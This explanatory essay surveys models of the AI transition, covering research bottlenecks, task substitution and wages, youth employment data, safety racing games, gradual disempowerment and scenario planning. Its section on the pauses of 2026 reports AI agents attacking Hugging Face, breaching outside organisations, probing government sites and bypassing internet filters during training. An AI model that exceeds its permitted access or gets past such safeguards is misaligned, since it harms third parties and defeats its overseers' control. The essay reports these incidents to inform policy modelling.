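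Experiments are one likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A million digital researchers with no spare chips could propose ideas but not test them. Nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace experiments. One study tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but its results were inconclusive.

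Algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Research by Gundlach and others, cited in the same paper, found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale. If that pattern continues, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until someone builds more data centres. However, developers may have found so many large-scale improvements because they were building larger systems and looked for improvements that suited those systems.

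AI might also help with only part of the research. Suppose training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute, training still needs half the original amount, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the process AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

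Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. METR tested a similar idea on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the volunteers needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a highly efficient version and made only small contributions. This is evidence that AI struggles once the easy improvements are gone, but it comes from one small training problem that people had already worked on intensively.

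AI research could also speed up enormously while most workers' jobs change slowly. AI may learn fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and improve much more slowly at tasks such as managing people.

### Tasks that hold back output

Tasks can hold back the whole economy, just as a neglected process holds back training. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can care for.

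How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace one task with another. If σ is 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in the relative price of a task leads firms to use about 5 per cent less of it relative to the others. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can make up for a lack of another.

GATE combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour, L:

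L = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here Tᵢ is the amount of work that people and AI do on task i. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Suppose that each task starts with one unit of work and that output is proportional to L. If AI then does unlimited work on half of the tasks, 1/Tᵢ is zero for those tasks and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.5, so L rises from 1 to 1 / 0.5 = 2, and output can at most double.

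If all the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the other half of the tasks, each remaining task has two units of work instead of one. The average of 1/Tᵢ falls to 0.25, and output can quadruple.

Epoch AI's default value for ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.6. The table compares how many times output can multiply at the two elasticities:

| Tasks with unlimited AI work | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ ≈ 0.6, workers stay | σ ≈ 0.6, workers move |
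|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 35 | 346 |

These are limits on the level of output, and growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches them. A fourfold rise requires growth of about 7 per cent a year over 20 years, or about 15 per cent a year over ten. The limits are also generous, because they assume that buildings and machines increase along with labour. If capital stayed fixed, a fourfold rise in labour would raise output only 2.5-fold under GATE's production function.

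A small difference in elasticity has a large effect when AI does most tasks. The studies behind Epoch AI's default put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87, but they measured the past economy. AI might raise the elasticity by making it easier to redesign work around the tasks that machines cannot do, or lower it by leaving mainly tasks that have no alternative.

### Do workers move?

By default, GATE assumes that workers move immediately to another task when AI takes over theirs. This understates the disruption because it ignores retraining, unemployment and the difficulty of moving house. GATE's alternative assumption is that each worker is born with the skills for a single task and can never leave it. This overstates the disruption, since even people who cannot change careers eventually retire, and their children can learn something else.

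Whatever the elasticity, the limit on output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f) if workers move to tasks that AI does not do, where f is the share of tasks that AI does. The limit is 1.4 times as high when AI does 30 per cent of tasks, and ten times as high when it does 90 per cent. Mobility therefore matters most late in the transition, but it is also hardest to imagine then, because almost everyone would have to move into a tenth of today's tasks.

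Epoch AI expects the choice between the two assumptions to have only modest effects on the path of growth. Potlogea and Ho found slower growth without reallocation, but they introduced doubts about automation and the returns to research at the same time, so their published result does not isolate the effect of reallocation. Real labour markets lie between the extremes. Epoch AI notes that studies of large economic shocks usually find substantial barriers to moving between industries, occupations and regions.

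The two assumptions have very different consequences for workers, even where their effects on growth are similar. Suppose again that AI does unlimited work on half of the tasks, that the elasticity is 0.5, and that people earn what they add to output. If everyone can move to the remaining tasks, everyone earns four times as much as before. If nobody can move, the half who already do those tasks earn four times as much and the other half earn nothing, because they compete with free labour. Average earnings still double, so the losses would not appear in a model that shows only averages.

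### What happens to wages?

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). As in GATE, more compute lets AI do more complex tasks. They conclude that wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, and on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Capital in their model includes the machines that do the automated work.

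A small example shows how the race works. It keeps the elasticity of 0.5 and lets people move freely, but gives the economy a limited number of digital workers, each as productive as one person:

| Tasks AI can do | Digital workers per person | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 75% | 27 | 12 | 9 |
| 100% | 27 | 28 | 1 |

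When AI can do half of the tasks, three digital workers per person make those tasks plentiful and human work scarce, so the wage more than doubles. If AI then learns another quarter of the tasks but the number of digital workers stays the same, people crowd into the remaining tasks, their work is no longer scarce, and the wage falls back to its original level even though output rises. Building many more digital workers then raises the wage to nine times its original level. Wages can therefore fall long before AI can do everything, if AI learns new tasks faster than firms can build the digital workers to do them.

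In the last row, firms no longer need people for any task, so extra digital workers still raise output but no longer make human labour more valuable. The wage cannot fall below its starting level in this example because labour is the only input. If production also needed a fixed stock of buildings and machines, with the share of output that GATE gives them, the wage would end up almost 70 per cent below its starting level.

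The danger can also be seen by comparing a worker's pay with the cost of AI that does the same work. In GATE, the hardest task takes 10²⁴ FLOP a year for each digital worker, which requires about $1 million of chips at today's prices. At 30 per cent depreciation, the chips alone cost $300,000 a year. Dividing Potlogea and Ho's $50 trillion of total pay by GATE's labour force of 3.6 billion gives a world average of about $14,000 per worker. People are therefore far cheaper at the hardest tasks for now. But if hardware and software together became 100 times more efficient, the digital worker would cost $3,000 a year, and few employers would pay a person more than that for the same work.

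Such a fall in wages requires AI to be able to do every human task, so it matters a great deal whether task complexity has an upper limit. GATE assumes that it does, since at some amount of compute AI can do everything. Suppose instead that every tenfold rise in compute lets AI do half of the remaining tasks, so that its share goes from 50 per cent to 75, then 87.5, and so on for ever. Some tasks are then always left for people. With enough digital workers and an elasticity of 0.5, wages could quadruple at each step. Korinek and Suh add that the supply of harder tasks must be endless and must also shrink slowly enough as complexity rises, or too little work remains to keep human labour scarce.

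The case for a limit is that the human brain has a finite capacity, so a machine with enough computing power should eventually match it at any task. But the list of tasks may keep growing, since people have repeatedly invented new kinds of work after machines took over the old ones. People may also insist on a human judge or priest however capable machines become, and the law might require one. Even so, new tasks help workers only if AI cannot learn them as quickly as people do. Today's data cannot settle the question, because an economy with a limit and one without could look identical until AI had automated most tasks.

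### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on whether the early stages of automation are already affecting jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow 3.5 to 5 million employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They divide occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

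The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

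The 19 per cent is a relative gap, not a share of jobs that AI has destroyed. Some of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and some young people may have chosen those jobs instead. If so, the figure partly measures workers moving between tasks, as GATE assumes by default.

The decline is largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. This pattern is consistent with automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down, which graduates learn in formal education, than at replacing the practical judgement that comes with experience.

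Firms have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them or cutting base pay. In the wage example above, everybody keeps working and only pay changes. A model of the next few years would need to let hiring change first and pay adjust slowly, or it would miss the main effect in the ADP data.

### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation. They rose steeply from March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and made it more expensive for firms to expand. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the gap to them soon after Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which fits interest rates at least as well as it fits AI. But the gap kept widening long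 after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so technology firms cutting back after hiring too many people cannot explain all of it.

Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the gap shrinks after controlling for each occupation's education level. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for graduates. Or AI itself may have reduced that demand because it is good at the work graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

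Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later decline is not just a return to normal. Their sample also contains too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations, lacks job titles for about 30 per cent of workers before they fill in the missing ones, and shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

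Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Their exposure scores indicate what AI could do in an occupation, not what each employer uses it for. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be more direct, but adopters may differ in other ways, such as already growing faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

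AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, because the gap is concentrated among young people in jobs where AI replaces tasks. If so, the effect on output could come much later than the effect on hiring. Today's experienced workers learned their judgement in entry-level jobs, so a firm that stops hiring beginners will have fewer experts to promote in ten years. GATE cannot include this delay, because workers in the model never gain experience.

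## How can governance be represented?

Laws, company rules and international agreements can change almost any link in a transition model. A modeller can let the user set the policy, calculate it from the choices of competing companies and states, or treat governments as part of the society that AI is changing. This decision determines whether the model can show a law losing its effect or a government failing to pass one.

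### Caps and taxes as settings

GATE contains no government, but Epoch AI suggests that users imitate one by capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware. Users can also represent a tax or subsidy on AI research with the add-on for research spillovers. The user chooses the policy before the simulation starts, and the model doesn't include lobbying against the policy, evasion or repeal.

Suppose a tax doubles the price of chips and firms keep spending the same amount. They get half as much compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude less. If compute otherwise grows by five orders of magnitude a decade, the tax delays AI by about seven months. The delay in GATE could be longer, because the planner would probably respond to the higher price by buying even fewer chips.

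A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Suppose a law forbids training runs of more than 10²⁷ physical FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the effective compute that the law permits rises tenfold in about 2.1 years, or in about 1.3 years if they become six times as efficient each year. To hold permitted effective compute steady at the threefold rate, the regulator would have to cut the legal limit by two-thirds every year, and the law would soon cover many more developers.

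Both rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI cites halving times of 9 to 16 months, which imply a tenfold gain in 2.5 to 4.4 years, while the highest estimate from Cunningham and colleagues implies the same gain in one year. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year at small scale, as Gundlach and others found, a cap that keeps training runs small could also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take almost six years.

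A limit on training also leaves inference unrestricted. In GATE, extra inference can provide up to a 316-fold boost, which equals about five years of algorithmic progress at a threefold improvement per year.

Because GATE leaves out accidents, it can estimate how much a cap would reduce output but not how much it would improve safety. Any cap that changes the planner's choices therefore looks like a loss in the model.

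### Why competitors cut safety

Game theory can be used to calculate how careful competing developers will be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins the race.
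- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds.

The parameter e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

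Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins. Each team wins one race in n, so this cost is ε / n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

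s = µ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ / (e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
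| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when capability matters more or enmity is lower, and it usually rises with the number of teams. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

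Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can also lower it. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In this model, governments can improve safety indirectly by building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, or directing research towards methods that give reckless teams little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities can also reduce risk, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can make trust harder to build.

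The paper's model has no regulator, but adding one to the case in the first row of the table shows how an enforced law differs from a promise. When neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and have an expected payoff of 0.25. If a law forces both to choose 0.9, each still has an even chance of winning and the expected payoff rises to 0.45, so both teams would welcome the law. If they only promise to choose 0.9 and one secretly chooses 0.75, that team's chance of winning rises to 64 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.48, while the chance of disaster doubles from 10 to about 20 per cent.

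The model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others later. The model also has only one winner, whereas real companies can release similar systems within months of each other.

### What simulation games add

People playing a simulation game can make choices that someone writing an equation would not expect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play four or more governments and technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Baidu, competing to develop "radically transformative AI". The game began as free-form role play in 2018 and gained a fixed structure at a five-day workshop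 in Oxford in 2019.

The findings come from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen. Several differ from the assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice*:

- Several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time, so there is more than one winner.
- Companies usually align with their own country. The losing side often uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
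- Spying is widespread, and players commonly steal model weights or secret algorithms.
- Companies emphasise safety to governments but often give it a lower priority internally.
- Government policy is slow and usually reacts to events. Changes of president also disrupt long-term American policy.

The military response matters because the race in the equations ends as soon as one team wins, while in the games the prospect of losing can itself cause a war. Spying would also change the result of the equations, because theft narrows the leader's advantage and a smaller advantage means less safety when everyone's capability is public.

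Cooperation in the games usually requires a government to partner with companies or nationalise them. Even then, trust is difficult and deception is common. This resembles the two-team example, in which each team gains by secretly breaking its promise.

The games are useful for finding links that a model should include, but they are weak evidence about how likely each outcome is. The designers built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so a race during play is not an independent finding. The facilitators say patterns occurred "often" or "generally" but give no counts. The players were also not the people who would make these decisions. Even American participants found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

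### When institutions need people less

In the racing model and the games, the interests that governments and companies pursue stay roughly the same throughout. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could change whose interests these institutions serve, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output, so most firms have to serve people to make money. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideologies are also limited, because one that destroys its followers usually disappears with them.

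AI could weaken all of these protections by doing work that people now do. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and whose citizens have less influence over them.

The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. The paper's appendix describes six links:

| Link | Examples of influence |
|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Advertising, ownership of media companies |
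| Economy to state | Lobbying, campaign donations |
| State to economy | Taxes, property law, regulation |
| State to culture | School curricula, censorship, public funding |
| Culture to state | Voting, political pressure |
| Culture to economy | Consumer tastes, stigma against an industry |

These links can form reinforcing loops. When automation makes companies richer, they can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Governments may then relax the rules, which lets companies automate more and become richer still.

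Resistance could also spread through these links. For example, voters who lose their jobs might demand regulation or a share of the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving one problem this way can worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

An invented formula shows how this could affect a model. Let d be the share of work that AI does. Suppose that demand for regulation is proportional to d and people's power to obtain it is proportional to 1 − d. The pressure for regulation is then d × (1 − d). It rises from 0.16 when AI does 20 per cent of the work to 0.25 at 50 per cent, then falls to 0.16 at 80 per cent and about 0.05 at 95 per cent. A modeller who measured the link only in the early years would conclude that automation leads to more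 regulation and would not predict the later fall.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. A model that measures only total output could show rapid growth in either case.

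### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Wages may disappear, but people would still own capital, so the income from AI would go to them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Wealthy human customers would also still influence the culture that companies produce.

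The notes also point out that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If these leaders had truthful AI advisers, they could see the danger coming and agree to avoid it. According to the notes, a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is perhaps a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection means that a model has to track who owns the capital, because income that goes to "people" may go to almost all of them or to a few thousand shareholders. The objection is much stronger against the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control than against the claim that most citizens will.

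Another suggestion in the notes is to deal with the problems as they appear, since a gradual process gives people time to learn. This works only if people keep enough power to act on what they learn. In the invented formula, waiting helps until AI does half of the work and then becomes increasingly harmful.

One of the paper's writers defends its broader claim in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make threats that they could not withdraw. The writer is uncertain, and thinks the answer depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

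Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper's scenario contains only feedback that reinforces the risk, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expected arrival of powerful AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology exists, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

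His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances and explain why they might fail. But they describe the loops in words, which cannot show whether resistance would grow faster than people's power to resist declined. A simulation would need estimates of both rates.

### Governance at every stage

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, offers a map on which to place these responses. The F-I-C-P framework, dated October 2026, has four stages:

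Finance → infrastructure → capability → productivity

Finance pays for data centres and chips, which make AI more capable, and more capable AI may raise productivity. Expected productivity gains then attract more finance. This loop resembles the small map at the start, except that investment in that map depends on current output. If investors expect much more than AI delivers, they may pay for data centres that never earn enough to repay the debt. GATE excludes this mistake by default because it assumes a planner with perfect foresight.

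Governance acts on all four stages of the chain and reacts to them, rather than forming a fifth stage at the end. A government might make companies disclose their debts, give researchers access to public computers, set safety requirements or help firms retrain workers. Financial trouble, unemployment or public distrust might then lead it to change those policies.

Herrera's main concern is "structural misalignment", which here means a mismatch between parts of the economy and society, not an AI system with the wrong goals. There are five kinds:

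- Investment in infrastructure depends on returns that may not arrive.
- A few companies control the infrastructure, so access to capable AI is unequal.
- AI improves faster than organisations learn to use it.
- Productivity rises, but most people do not benefit.
- Governance changes too slowly to correct the other mismatches.

The effect of a delay in governance is easy to quantify for the training cap. Suppose officials choose a limit and the law takes effect three years later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the law permits 27 times as much effective compute as the officials intended. If they improve sixfold a year, it permits 216 times as much.

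Herrera adds that good regulation does not guarantee control. Spain benefits from strong European Union rules and public funding but still depends on foreign companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and many AI models. A model with a single variable for "strength of governance" could not distinguish the power to write a rule from the power to change what foreign developers build.

Herrera describes the framework as conceptual and says he has neither tested it nor turned it into a formal dynamic model. Its productivity equation lists the variables that matter but doesn't specify how much each one matters. Because governance affects and responds to every stage, almost any observation would fit the framework. The individual mismatches are easier to test. For example, researchers could compare growth in AI capability with productivity growth in firms that do and do not reorganise their work.

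### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 illustrate why a modeller cannot always set governance in advance. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

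OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got past internet filters during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). These differing accounts make it harder for a modeller to tell what kind of event leads a company to stop.

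A model could represent such decisions with a rule that a company stops training for a certain time when it detects a serious incident. If each pause lasted two weeks (an invented figure), one incident a year would reduce training time by 4 per cent and six would reduce it by 23 per cent. If more capable systems cause more incidents, the pauses form a balancing loop, because they slow progress more as AI becomes more capable. A user who entered a fixed 4 per cent slowdown would miss this effect.

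The rule has to include detection. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. There could be fewer pauses because safeguards had improved or because incidents had gone unnoticed, and the number of pauses alone would not show which.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, so in the two-team example it is closer to a promise than to a law. External auditors could make a secret cut in safety easier to detect, but a modeller would still have to specify what happens to a company that is caught.

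## What decisions can these models inform?

Governments have to settle laws, budgets and emergency plans before anyone knows how quickly AI will advance. A transition model can help even if nobody trusts its numbers as a forecast. Planners can use its drivers to build scenarios and compare how policies would perform in each. They can also use it to work out which uncertainties are worth resolving and which events should make them change their plans.

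### Building scenarios from drivers

Morphological analysis helps planners consider more than the first few futures that come to mind. They list the drivers, give each a few possible values and write down every combination. They then strike out the combinations whose values contradict each other and choose a small, varied set from the rest.

Suppose planners consider five drivers: the speed of AI progress, the strictness of regulation, the number of leading developers, the openness of their models and the difficulty of alignment. If each driver has three possible values, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Very fast progress is hard to reconcile with a strict worldwide cap on training, and ruling out that pair removes 27 combinations. A single leading developer is hard to reconcile with free downloads of the best models, because rivals could copy them. Ruling out that pair as well leaves 192.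 Checking pairs also requires only 90 judgements instead of 243, because five drivers form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of values.

Adding more drivers quickly makes the list of combinations unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that proposes scenario planning for AI risk, describes how two groups of researchers handled this. Hua and Belfield studied how well European Union competition law would work under different forms of AI development. Their five drivers gave 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against each driver separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 drivers and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each driver and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers, so the quality of the scenarios depends on the quality of the experts' forecasts.

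Assessing one driver at a time is easier, but it misses how drivers interact. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, the same person might want AGI sooner, because its benefits would arrive earlier. A planner who looked only at dates would miss that a policy delaying AGI could help if alignment is hard but do harm if it is easy.

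### From 512 combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis in a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team started with 25 drivers that could alter major policy or investment decisions, and kept nine. It dropped drivers that matter mainly through their effect on others, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly follow from others, such as job losses. Each of the nine was a yes-or-no statement:

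- AI agents can reliably do common work tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can make AI research at least three times as fast.
- Safeguards are strong enough to prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method for aligning systems that people can no longer supervise accurately.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
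- Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have agreed binding limits on AI development.

Nine such statements give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets to exclude and describes four exclusions. If those were the only ones, 210 combinations remained. The team then grouped these into ten narratives by deciding which differences mattered for policy, so much more of the narrowing came from judgement than from logic.

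Some of the exclusions are also matters of judgement. One removes every world with a race between America and China but no automated AI research, because the team thought AI would not become a national security priority without automated research. But governments might race just because they expect it to arrive. Another removes worlds in which one developer leads by a year and the American lead over China is less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. Read literally, this also removes worlds in which a Chinese developer leads by a year.

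The team also left out scenarios in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think this combination unlikely. That choice is sensible for emergency planning, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to the benefits of releasing the most powerful models.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long rivalry without war, so the team wrote an ending for each outcome.

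Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, published the result in July 2025 as five scenarios, each with more than one ending. They arrange the scenarios by how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is:

- The Plateau: progress slows and smaller, cheaper models spread.
- Big AI: a few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight.
- Diplomacy: a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training compute.
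- Arms Race: the American and Chinese governments compete for a decisive advantage.
- Take-off: AI systems improve themselves and progress becomes extremely rapid.

In The Plateau, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt in 2027 with five times more compute than any public model has used. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly better. Funding collapses, but cheap AI tools remain in wide use and people have time to adapt.

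In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the training run succeeds. Within months a rival matches the resulting model and lets anyone download its own, which has safeguards against harmful changes. By December outsiders have removed the safeguards, and criminals use the altered models for a wave of ransomware attacks. Governments eventually ban open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

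The Centre for Future Generations gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The team chose the numbers in its graphs of training compute to fit the scenarios, rather than getting them from a simulation. For example, it made the largest training run initially grow 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off. The graphs show how the scenarios differ but can't help readers judge which is more likely.

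### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Planners can test a policy by asking what it would do in each scenario. An early ban on publishing powerful models might have prevented the attacks in Decentralised Mayhem. In A Bright Winter, the same ban could have removed some of the open models that kept prices low. Better cyber defences would help in both scenarios.

A policy is robust if it works acceptably in every plausible scenario, even if it is not the best policy in any of them. Choice by expected value instead weights each result by its probability and picks the policy with the best average. The difference is clear in an invented example, where a government can prepare for fast automation by expanding retraining and unemployment insurance:

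| Choice | Cost if automation is slow | Cost if automation is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 |

If fast automation has a 30 per cent chance, waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 = 15, so preparing is better. At 10 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is only 5, so waiting is better. At 20 per cent, both options have an expected loss of 10.

One form of robust choice needs no probabilities. The government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more it pays than it would have paid had it known the future. Its maximum regret is 10 if it prepares and 40 if it waits, so it prepares. This rule is useful when officials cannot agree whether the chance is 10 or 30 per cent.

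The rule can also be wasteful. The government would still prepare if fast automation had only a 1 per cent chance of happening, and would give up as much as 25 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Sarma and colleagues warn that fear of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Nobody can count the inventions that a premature regulation prevented, so that loss is easier to overlook than a disaster, which people can readily picture.

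Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense if it is further off. Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines, so even the first group of investments would not help in every case.

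How robust a policy looks also depends on which scenarios planners include. If they leave out every future in which open models do good, a ban on open models will look more robust than it is.

### Threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis proposes judging a strategy within a scenario against a threat model, which describes how an existential catastrophe could come about, and a theory of victory, which describes how humanity could avoid one. In an arms race, for example, a planner could ask whether a treaty would interrupt the steps that lead to war and whether it would bring the world closer to lasting control over dangerous AI.

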